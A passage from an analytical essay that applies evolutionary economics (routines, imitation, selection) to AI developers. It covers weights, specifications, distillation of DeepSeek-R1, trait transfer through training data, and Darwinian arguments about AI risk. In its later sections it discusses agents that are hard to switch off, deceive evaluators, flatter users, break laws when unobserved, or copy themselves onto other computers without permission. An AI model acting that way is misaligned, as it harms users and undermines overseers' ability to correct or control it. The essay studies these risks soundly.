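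Winter points out that economists tolerate behavioural economics, which also denies that people optimize but mostly studies individuals. This fits his explanation, but the strength of behavioural economists' evidence would explain it equally well. He credits Richard Thaler, a leading behavioural economist, with finding questions on which the mainstream had a definite view and producing strong evidence against that view, often from experiments. Evolutionary economists have had few such results. Their best-known early success, the growth simulation, matched totals that many other models could match.

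Bloom and colleagues' experiment in Indian textile plants helps to separate the two explanations. It provided strong evidence about what happens inside firms, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, one of the discipline's leading journals, published it. This suggests that a shortage of decisive tests hurt the theory more than its subject matter did, though the experiment came three decades after the book, and attitudes may have changed by then.

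Simulations were also harder to build on than equations. The simple version of Aghion and Howitt's model takes a few pages of algebra, and a student can change one assumption and work out the consequences. Researchers who wanted to change Nelson and Winter's models first had to reconstruct poorly documented programs. But this cannot be the whole explanation. Many equilibrium models now need computers too, and the models that central banks use still leave out search and selection, even though computing has become cheap.

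The simulations did not always gain realism in exchange. Pavitt (2002), in *Knowledge about knowledge since Nelson & Winter*, complains that modellers often treat a firm, its product and its technology as the same thing for mathematical convenience, whereas large firms have many products and even more technologies. Some models also leave the choice between products entirely to the market, although firms reject many of their own ideas before customers see them.

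Several evolutionary economists blame the field's lack of unity. Stoelhorst (2014), in *The future of evolutionary economics is in a vision from the past*, agrees with Winter and Witt that the field is theoretically fragmented and has done little to change mainstream economics. Dollimore and Hodgson (2014), in *Four Essays on Economic Evolution*, find enormous advances since 1982 but relatively little development of the overall theory.

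Fragmentation may be more a result of the theory's marginal position than a cause of it. Researchers who moved to business schools had to make their careers in strategy or innovation studies, so they had little reason to work on a common theory. Economics journals cited the book more often than management journals did until 1990, eight years after Jovanovic's model appeared. Italian economists, who more often stayed in economics departments, produced many of the later models and data sets, but their work did not enter the mainstream either. Stoelhorst doubts that converting mainstream economists should be the main goal, and would rather evolutionary economists worked with other evolutionary social scientists.

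Pavitt also judged the theory by how much it had improved empirical understanding and helped policymakers. He found most progress where evidence came from outside evolutionary economics. For example, the usual argument for public funding of basic research treats the results as information that anyone can use for free. If so, small countries could leave the research to the United States, but several in north-western Europe do more of it than the United States does, relative to their size. Companies also publish findings they could have kept secret.

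Both facts make sense if much of the knowledge is tacit. A country then needs its own researchers to use foreign results, and a company publishes to attract university scientists who know things that are not in their papers. Most of the evidence came from sociologists, policymakers and applied economists outside the evolutionary school.

Pavitt found the least progress where evolutionary economists mainly debated theory among themselves. After twenty years, nobody had turned routines into categories that managers or innovation researchers could use. He suggested starting with tasks every large innovating firm must do, such as coordinating research, production and marketing, and then comparing the routines different firms use for them.

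## Whether model weights, specifications and training recipes are like routines

A company that develops AI models is a hard case for the theory because its main business is research, and Nelson and Winter admitted that research organizations did not fit their framework neatly. But much of what such a company knows is in files that anyone with access can copy perfectly. This makes it easier to separate written knowledge from what the staff know than it would be in a bakery or a chip plant.

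### How developers make a model

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Its responses depend on its weights, billions of numbers set by training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. Companies with stronger models disclose much less, but their training stages are broadly the same.

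Developers first collect web pages, academic papers and code, remove duplicates and decide how much of each source to use. In pretraining, the model predicts this text token by token, and the training program keeps adjusting the weights to improve the predictions. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion weights and trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens at this stage. It then trained on another 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and questions with answers, and on a set of long documents.

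After pretraining, a model can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. Developers then train it to imitate examples of good answers, and also train it on pairs of better and worse answers and on problems whose solutions a program can check. Throughout, they evaluate the model on fixed sets of questions and use the scores to decide what to change. When they release it, they publish the weights or sell access to a copy that runs on their own computers.

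Olmo 3 took about 56 days on 1,024 chips from the start of training to the final evaluation, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip per hour. Pretraining took about 47 of those days. The figures leave out most of the research, since the staff had worked out the method on smaller models.

A routine is a repeated pattern of coordinated action that persists when staff change. Five things in this process might play that role: the weights; the specification, which is the developer's written statement of how its models should behave; the training recipe, which covers the data mixture, code, settings and order of steps; the evaluations; and the staff's know-how.

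| | Does it persist? | Do people copy it? | How exact is the copy? | Does success spread it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Usually until the next generation | Yes, if they have the file | Identical | Yes, through wider use and adapted versions |
| Specification | Until the developer revises it | Anyone can copy a published one | Identical text, but conduct may differ | No clear evidence |
| Recipe and code | Often across generations, with changes | Yes, as far as developers publish them | Identical code, but results vary | Yes, mainly by imitation |
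| Evaluations | Until they become too easy or the questions leak | Yes | Identical questions, but testing methods vary | Yes, though popularity can spoil a test |
| Know-how | While people stay and keep practising | By hiring and working together | Imperfect | Probably, but hard to measure |

### Weights and their descendants

A developer can copy an AI model's weights perfectly by copying a file. Nelson and Winter's models assume perfect copying, which the franchise chain did not achieve. If an AI model sells well, its developer can run it on ten times as many computers without any loss of accuracy.

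Weights also resemble a routine as Hodgson defines it, a stored capacity to respond to cues. But he meant a capacity spread across an organized group, with each person holding part of it, whereas the weights are all stored in a single file. Within the developer's organization, weights are closer to a product or a machine than to a routine.

Weights seldom last long enough for market selection to have much effect. Olmo 3's developers kept most of the design and settings of their previous model, OLMo 2, along with its way of dividing text into tokens. But they built new data sets for every stage and trained new weights from scratch, so anything Olmo 3 inherited came through the recipe, the data and the staff. On 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, the 32-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 scored 4.6 percent, and an extended version of Olmo 3 scored 80.6 percent.

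Within a generation, weights do pass from one model to another. Outsiders often fine-tune a published model, or train it further on new examples, because this costs far less than training one from scratch. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg traced such relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing them, in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). One IBM model had 146 descendants over several generations, although only two of its 18 direct offspring had any of their own.

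Laufer and colleagues compared the traits listed on each model's page, such as its task, languages and licence. If changes were random, a model should resemble its parent more than its siblings, the other models adapted from that parent. For example, if each fine-tuned model kept a random 80 percent of its parent's traits, two siblings would both keep only about 64 percent of them. But the study found that siblings were more alike than parent and child, so people who adapted the same model must have tended to change it in the same direction.

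Licences changed in about 15 percent of cases, mostly towards more permissive terms and sometimes in apparent breach of the original ones. When the researchers put the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the data, 84 percent of the changes went in the same direction along that order. If the changes had been random, about half would have done so.

This is good evidence of directed change, but the study measured descriptions of models, not their behaviour. About 30 percent of the derived models' pages contained wording that marked them as automatically generated, so two siblings may look alike because their makers used the same software to write the pages. Whoever uploads a model also chooses its licence, so a new licence need not reflect any change in the weights.

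### The specification as a written procedure

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a new specification for its Claude models. The document sets out the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour and, by its own account, plays a crucial role in training. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), Anthropic uses it to produce training examples and to rank the model's responses.

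The constitution resembles the card on the bakery wall, a nominal routine in Winter's terms, and Claude's conduct corresponds to the true routine. The text and the conduct are more closely connected than in the bakery, since Anthropic uses one to shape the other. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that before the constitution was published, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values that was not in its standing instructions. Askell confirmed that Anthropic had trained the model on it.

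The model had evidently learned the text, but its behaviour may still depart from it. Only tests of Claude's behaviour can show how closely it follows the constitution.

Anthropic gave up almost all rights to the text, so a rival may copy all of it. But if the rival used different base weights, examples and ranking methods, the resulting model might behave quite differently. Claude's commercial success would also be a poor reason to copy the text, because customers may choose Claude for its programming skill, just as a bakery may prosper because of its location.

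Specifications can also change abruptly. Azar reports that the new constitution moved from rigid rules towards reasoning from principles. The constitution lists several Claude models among its authors, so existing models had some part in writing the document that will shape their successors.

### Recipes and the attempts to reproduce DeepSeek-R1

Developers often start from a rival's recipe. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) reports that the Chinese developer of Qwen started with the architecture of Meta's Llama, and that Kimi K2 started with that of DeepSeek-V3. The playbook recommends starting from a proven design because it contains years of other people's corrections. It also recommends testing that each change helps before adopting it. Winter and Szulanski gave franchise chains similar advice about copying a template.

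Even a written recipe may not work the same way elsewhere. Earlier research had recommended that computer code make up a quarter of the training data. When Hugging Face's team tried this for their small model SmolLM3, its scores on English tests fell significantly, so they used 10 percent.

The constant testing differs from search in Nelson and Winter's growth model, where firms look for something better only when profits fall below a threshold. Hugging Face's team runs small experiments before every large training run, however well the last model did. Such testing is itself a routine for search, and it would be easier to explain with a theory of optimizing than with one of satisficing.

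The Chinese company DeepSeek provided an unplanned test of copying in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step. It published the weights and a report on the method. The report named the learning algorithm and described the reward system, but DeepSeek withheld the training data and many of the settings, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025).

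Most imitators worked around the missing information through distillation: they had R1 solve large numbers of problems, kept the solutions that passed a check, and trained smaller models on them. Zhang and colleagues describe eight outside data sets in detail, all of which drew on R1's solutions. The data sets ranged from 817 to 1.4 million examples.

Hugging Face's *Open R1* set out to reproduce R1 in three steps: distillation, then learning by reward alone, then the full sequence of training. Three weeks after R1's release, the project published 220,000 solutions and reported that models trained on them matched DeepSeek's own distilled models. By May 2025 it had a more general model with 7 billion weights, which scored 52.7 percent on the mathematics competition, compared with 51.3 percent for DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. DeepSeek's model did better on another mathematics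 test, scoring 93.5 percent against 89.0.

A year later, the team still listed only the first step as complete. The other steps may have been too difficult, or the team may have turned to other work. Other groups tried learning by reward alone. *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) puts the best open result for a model of this size at 43.3 percent on the same competition, lower than distillation had achieved.

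A model with a complete published recipe took longer to catch up. The extended version of Olmo 3, which had gone through reward-based training, scored 80.6 percent in late 2025, and its developers published all of its data and code. In their tests, DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size scored 70.3 percent. Olmo 3 therefore beat its DeepSeek counterpart after nearly a year, whereas an outside group had matched a smaller distilled model in weeks. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, which announced the model, also refers to replications of models "that came out 6 to 12 months ago". One case and a passing remark are not enough to estimate how far imitators usually lag, especially as the Olmo team was not trying to copy R1.

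Distillation has no close parallel among IBM's imitators. British Tabulating Machines had IBM's equipment, but its salesmen and engineers could not learn from the equipment how to work together. Developers who trained their models on R1's outputs obtained much of its ability without learning how to create such a model themselves, so many would need another developer's model to make the next advance.

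Evaluation results were also hard to reproduce. Hugging Face ran DeepSeek's published models on the same questions and got somewhat different scores. The largest distilled model scored 63.0 percent on the mathematics competition, while DeepSeek had reported 70.0 percent. DeepSeek had not said how many answers it sampled for each question. With only 30 problems, chance could also account for some of the gap.

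A test can also become less useful as it spreads. Zhang and colleagues note that several public training sets contain problems from a widely used mathematics test. A model trained on these sets may score well because they include the answers.

### Traits that pass through training data

A model that learns from another model's answers can acquire more than the skill its developers want. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and re-examines a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love cats and then had it continue sequences of numbers. Cloud and colleagues discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers and trained a student model on the rest. The student came from the same original model as the teacher and never saw the instruction, but in some cases it began to name cats as its favourite animal.

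Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. In one version of the experiment, the student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers, up from 9 percent before training. The figure was only 13 percent when the experimenters left out a standard opening instruction that the student had seen during training. The trait also passed to the student only when they trained a small addition to the weights instead of adjusting all of them, and the best size for the addition depended on the animal.

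Later work suggests that traits can pass more reliably through ordinary answers, even between models with different origins. Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, trained two versions of one Qwen model, one that tended to accept a risk of harm to people to achieve a business goal and one that tended to avoid it. Both versions then answered the same science and knowledge questions. The researchers trained smaller models on only the correct answers, which included no harmful requests or refusals.

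A student model from IBM's Granite family avoided harm in 52 percent of test scenarios when trained on the cautious teacher's answers, and in 28 percent when trained on the other teacher's. Much of the signal was in the roughly 2 percent of tokens where the two teachers would have differed. Leaving these tokens out of training reduced the gap from 23 to 10 percentage points, with no significant loss of skill. Having another model rewrite the answers did not remove the effect.

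The results were weaker and less consistent with teachers from the Mistral family. The students also showed no consistent difference in how often they complied with harmful requests. Tang and Yen deliberately made the teachers differ, so it remains unclear how strongly traits transfer when nobody has tried to create them. The amount of data may also matter. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), measured transfer more than quadrupled when the number of examples rose from 10,000 to 60,000.

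This kind of inheritance resembles the artillery crews' pause for horses that were no longer there. The trait persists although no one chose it, and it may not appear in the recipe or the specification. It can also spread because developers choose a teacher model for its skill and may get unrelated tendencies with it.

### What the staff know

The knowledge closest to Nelson and Winter's original idea is the staff's ability to carry out a training run and recognize when it is going wrong. Hugging Face's playbook describes how its team trained SmolLM3 for nearly a month on 384 chips. Smaller trials had gone smoothly, but within hours of the launch, training slowed sharply, partly because of storage and partly because of a data-loading program that the team had never used for such a long run.

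The team replaced the program with one from their previous model. Training sped up, but the model's errors now fluctuated more from step to step. This reminded them of a bug from a few years earlier, when their code had shuffled the documents but not the passages within each batch of training text. They found that the replacement read each document's passages in order, so one long, poor file could fill a whole batch. They then shuffled the individual passages. After a trillion tokens, however, the model was doing worse than a smaller predecessor had at the same stage.

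The team had tested nearly every other change, so they suspected the method of splitting the model between chips. They found that both chips were using the same random numbers to set their starting weights, which made the two halves too similar. They fixed the fault within a day of noticing the problem and started the run again.

Anyone can now copy the corrected line of code, but it is harder to copy the team's memory of an old bug and its habit of testing one change at a time. Tunstall, in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs*, says that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper. Tunstall helped write the playbook, so this is not independent evidence.

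Some of this judgement seems hard to write down. Marin, an open project that publishes its training runs, used an existing recipe to train a larger model and saw many more sudden jumps in the model's errors than at the smaller size. Outside observers could see the records, but some thought the run was doomed while others thought the jumps were acceptable.

Know-how may also belong to individuals more than to organizations, as Felin and Foss would suspect. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) reports that one person kept the run going on most days. Hugging Face's team thinks two or three people could now pretrain a model like Llama 3, given enough computing power. If so, a rival could acquire much of the know-how it needs by hiring a few people. But these people would rely on tools and published recipes from many others, and the later stages of training require a larger group.

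The playbook describes training as "learning-by-doing" and argues that teams that train a model every quarter improve much faster than those that train one a year, citing Qwen and DeepSeek as examples. The claim fits Nelson and Winter's view that organizations remember by doing. But both examples are successes, and money and chips may explain their frequent releases as much as practice does.

People take know-how from lab to lab. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, for example, which makes it a spin-off like the car makers around Detroit. As with those car makers, the new firm's success cannot show how much came from the parent's methods and how much from the founders' talent. Researchers could test this better by tracking specific choices, such as how a lab mixes its data or decides to restart a run, and checking whether they change after the lab hires from a particular rival.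 They would have to exclude choices that anyone could have found in a paper.

### When AI writes the code

As AI systems write more of the labs' code, some tacit knowledge will probably become explicit. A programmer may remember an old bug without ever recording it, but an AI system needs access to a record, and it can leave a detailed log of its own work. A lab with good logs should lose less knowledge when someone leaves, but the logs would also make it easier for a departing employee or an intruder to take that knowledge elsewhere.

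Other know-how could end up in the weights of the model that writes the code. It would still be tacit in the sense that nobody could read it there or fully explain it, but the lab could copy it exactly. In Nelson and Winter's theory, by contrast, tacit knowledge is hard to copy, which helps firms stay different. If rival labs all used the same coding model, that part of their know-how would be the same. If a lab kept its best model to itself, rivals could not get this know-how just by hiring the lab's staff.

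Such knowledge might last no longer than the weights. A new model trained from scratch would have to learn it from logs, code and the old model's output. Staff would also get less practice at tracing faults. If skills deteriorate without use, as Nelson and Winter argued, they may struggle with a fault that the AI misses.

Labs could measure how much still depends on their staff. They could give the same coding model and recipe to an experienced team and to capable newcomers, plant a fault like the one in SmolLM3, and compare how long each group takes to find it. By giving half of the newcomers the logs of earlier runs, they could also see how much of the experienced team's advantage comes from knowledge the lab has written down.

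## What the economic record implies for Darwinian arguments about AI

If a model can pick up unchosen tendencies from its teacher, competition between models may determine which tendencies spread. Some researchers think it will favour harmful ones, an argument best known from Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). The argument resembles Friedman's claim that competition leaves only firms that act like profit maximizers, so Winter's work on when Friedman's claim holds is useful for assessing it.

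### From variation to selfishness

Hendrycks takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. He expects AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to meet all three because companies will adapt agents to different jobs, new models inherit designs, data and training environments from older ones, and people will copy the agents that work best.

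The last step is that the agents that spread will tend to be selfish. Hendrycks calls an agent selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at people's expense, whether or not it intends this. For example, an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and can also commit a crime when that would be to its advantage. An agent that is awkward to switch off will probably run for longer. A model that tells users what they want to hear may attract more of them than an accurate one. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with two colleagues, also calls it selfish for an AI to help people build successors that are more intelligent and harder to understand.

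If a few developers loosen their agents' limits and win customers, the others have to follow or shrink, so the argument does not require most developers to be reckless. Hendrycks already sees signs of this pressure. Engineers could inspect the rules of IBM's 1997 chess program Deep Blue, but developers have since moved to systems that learn their own methods because these perform better.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) demonstrated in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* that a harmful trait does not even need to be profitable itself. They gave 20 agents, all running the same Claude model, slightly different standing instructions and had them solve arithmetic problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In another, mistakes were free but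 each token of output cost 1. When an agent went bankrupt, it was replaced by a new one that received a reworded copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents. The agents never learned how the market paid or how well they had done.

When mistakes cost agents money, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent. When tokens cost them money, they used about half as many, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent, because the model makes more mistakes when it writes out less of its working. One surviving set of instructions began "You are a silent calculator". In a third version, the researchers removed agents at random and accuracy rose to 67 percent, possibly by chance, so rewording the instructions does not by itself explain the fall to 10 percent.

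The experiment shows that selection can produce useless agents even though nobody wanted them and no agent schemed. However, its customers kept paying for wrong answers, which most real customers would not do for long.

### Winter's conditions applied to AI

Hendrycks argues that selection can make AI systems behave as though they intended a result even if they don't, as Friedman argued about firms. Winter found that selection has this effect on firms only if the behaviour already exists, lasts, leads to growth and stays advantageous while it spreads. Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment met these conditions by design.

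Markets can select only from the models and agents that people put into use. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich compare AI systems to domestic animals. Breeders got rid of aggressive dogs, and many breeds became docile as a result. This process meets all of Lewontin's conditions. Developers likewise decide which models to build, release and retire, and can reject those that show signs of deceit. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous, since an army might breed them to kill.

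In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) object that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a million conversations. Testers who run 10,000 conversations have about a 1 percent chance of seeing it, but a billion conversations with customers would include about a thousand cases. This is a good reason to worry about rare failures, but it gives little reason to expect selection for them, because a trait that appears so seldom has little effect on how well a model sells.

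Traits must also survive from one generation to the next. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each gets. In this model, the average system need not get better at winning computing power, and may even get worse, because a successful system can design unsuccessful descendants. Harris proves that the best achievable type takes over if success has an upper limit and every system has some minimum chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself. The second condition is close to Winter's requirement that firms keep their rules long enough for selection to work.

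Harris uses the Price equation, which separates selection from changes in the trait during copying:

change in the average trait = effect of selection + average change from parent to offspring

Suppose two models each have half of all use. One gives in to mistaken users 20 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, so the average is 15 percent. If use of the first model grows by 10 percent while use of the second stays the same, the average rises to about 15.2 percent. If developers then cut each model's rate by a tenth in the next version, the average falls to about 13.7 percent. Use of the first model would have had to double, rather than grow by 10 percent, to keep the average at 15 percent after that cut.

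Redesign can also make things worse. Hendrycks points out that people who reward a model for answers they believe are right will sometimes reward it for agreeing with their mistakes. The average level of this trait would then rise even if no customer changed models. In Nelson and Winter's terms, the trait would spread through the developers' search rather than through market selection.

The third condition is that the trait leads to growth. Among French, Italian and American manufacturers, even a long-standing lead in productivity did little for growth, so we should not assume that a subtler trait, such as reluctance to be switched off, has much effect on a model's sales. But the Indian textile firms could grow only as fast as their owners' families could supply managers, whereas a developer with enough chips can run as many copies of a model as customers want, so selection among models could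 be much stronger than selection among factories.

It is also unclear which traits the market rewards. Boudry and Friederich note that air travel and nuclear power became safer under competition, given regulation, liability and customers who cared about safety. But AI users may not notice faults as readily as airline passengers hear about crashes, because they may mistake flattery for good advice. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that people select AI for usefulness, which makes it sycophantic rather than domineering. In the mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), behaviour that benefits people survives competition only if it also gives the AI systems that practise it an advantage over others. Selection may then favour a mixture of helpful and self-serving behaviour.

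Harris shows that if fooling human evaluators adds to a system's success, selection will favour both real ability and deception. He suggests rewarding systems for objective results on well-defined tasks. That would help against flattery, but the measure also has to include everything customers need. The price per token in Pilgrim and colleagues' market was objective but left out some of those needs.

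Finally, conditions have to stay stable while the trait spreads. Hendrycks argues that AI needs less time because the spread depends on the number of generations. Suppose a variant with 1 percent of a population gains 2 percent on the others in each generation. It needs about 230 generations to reach half the population, which takes more than two centuries at one generation a year but less than eight months at one a day. Exact copying also helps because it preserves the advantage, whereas franchise outlets lost some of theirs as they drifted from their template.

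Selection by profit can work only as fast as profits arrive. A developer may need months of sales to learn whether customers prefer a new model, and by then it may be training a replacement. Agents that do thousands of automatically scored tasks a day provide much quicker feedback. If a company copies the instructions of its best-scoring agents every night, selection among them could be fast and strong, with little human judgement involved.

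Selection would be even stronger among systems that copied themselves without permission. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves this way by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Boudry and Friederich agree that systems competing like this for many generations would be dangerous, because no developer would be choosing among them. But advanced systems might deliberately redesign their successors, and blind selection would then affect them less.

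### Competition among AI developers

*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) extends the Price equation to separate selection between organizations from selection among the AI agents inside them. This matters because a trait can spread at one level and not the other. If a developer grows because of its sales staff, for example, all its models' traits spread too.

Among AI developers, the early history looks entrepreneurial. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but OpenAI, founded only in 2015, reached a mass market first with ChatGPT. Anthropic (2021) and DeepSeek (2023) are younger still. The lead has also changed. In Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, OpenAI's GPT-4 models were first from May 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed them in March 2024.

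Since then the pattern has become more routinized. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were among the leaders in 2023 and still are, although their order keeps changing. Few newcomers can raise the money for large training runs, and each run builds on code, data and experience from earlier ones. But companies have little protection against imitation. Outsiders matched one of DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models within months, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Frontier AI therefore combines the cumulative learning of a routinized regime with the easy imitation of an entrepreneurial one.

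This mixture weakens selection among developers. When rivals copy an advantage within months, it has little time to shift market share, and with only a few firms, luck can easily outweigh merit. A small group can also agree on limits more easily than a large one, and Hendrycks accepts that coordination could prevent selection from working.

Boudry and Friederich add that when developers borrow from one another, lines of descent become tangled and natural selection "loses traction". That is true of selection in the strict sense, but it is only partly reassuring, because imitation can act faster than selection. In the bakery town, one act of imitation lowered costs as much as nearly nine years of selection. If developers train their models on the answers of whichever model is most popular, that model's flaws could spread just as quickly.

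Companies that build agents on top of these models can enter the market cheaply, try many variants and copy each other's instructions, so selection among them may depend much less on the choices of a few laboratories.

### Whether the market punishes restraint

Hendrycks's argument implies that a developer that slows down for safety will lose ground. A possible test came in November 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. If rivals are three months apart, six weeks is half the gap. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay and calling it "very substantial".

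The decision counts against the most extreme version of the argument, in which competition leaves developers no choice. It does not yet show the commercial cost of restraint, because any effect on customers can appear only once the delayed model would have been on sale. Even then, the cause will be hard to identify. Anthropic might lose customers because a rival cut its prices, or gain them because they trust a careful company or because it was already doing well enough to afford a delay. The cost would also be smaller if rivals slowed down, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that OpenAI also wants to pace development.

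A single delay is also not a routine, and selection could act on restraint only if restraint became one. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". If some developers made such pacing a rule years before others did, researchers could compare the two groups' growth. The comparison would still be weak, because there are so few companies and they would not be randomly assigned to adopt the rule.

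### A study of one trait

The economic theory was most informative when researchers specified what was spreading, in which industry, and how they would measure it. People who make Darwinian arguments about AI often switch between models, agents and companies without saying which of them selection acts on. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) similarly calls for measurable thresholds for deciding when an AI deployment can evolve enough to need controls.

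Sycophancy would be a good trait to study because it is common, measurable and plausibly profitable. Researchers could define it as the share of questions on which a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees without giving a reason. They would keep the questions secret so that developers could not train on them. They would test every version of every model on a service where customers can switch between developers by changing a setting, and the service would supply monthly figures for use, price and speed.

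With two years of data, the researchers could use the Price equation to split the change in average sycophancy into the part due to customers switching models and the part due to developers changing their models between versions. They would treat new and discontinued models separately, as Foster and colleagues did with factories. They could also reshuffle the sycophancy scores among the models many times to see how much change in the average chance alone would produce.

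These figures would not show that sycophancy causes growth, since a sycophantic model may also be cheaper or better at writing. To test this, a developer could train two versions of a model that are as alike as possible except in sycophancy, and randomly assign consenting customers to them for three months. Both versions should stay within the range of sycophancy already on the market, because *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* warns that flattery can make people with unrealistic beliefs more extreme. The researchers would then use the difference in usage between the versions to predict the next year's changes in market share, and publish the prediction in advance.

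Hendrycks and his critics both expect AI to flatter people, so the study could not settle whether selection also favours power-seeking, but it could show where to intervene. If sycophancy rose mainly from one version of a model to the next, developers could reduce it by changing how they train their models. If it rose because customers moved to the models that flattered them, a developer that fixed the problem alone would lose business, which would strengthen the case for a rule that binds all developers.
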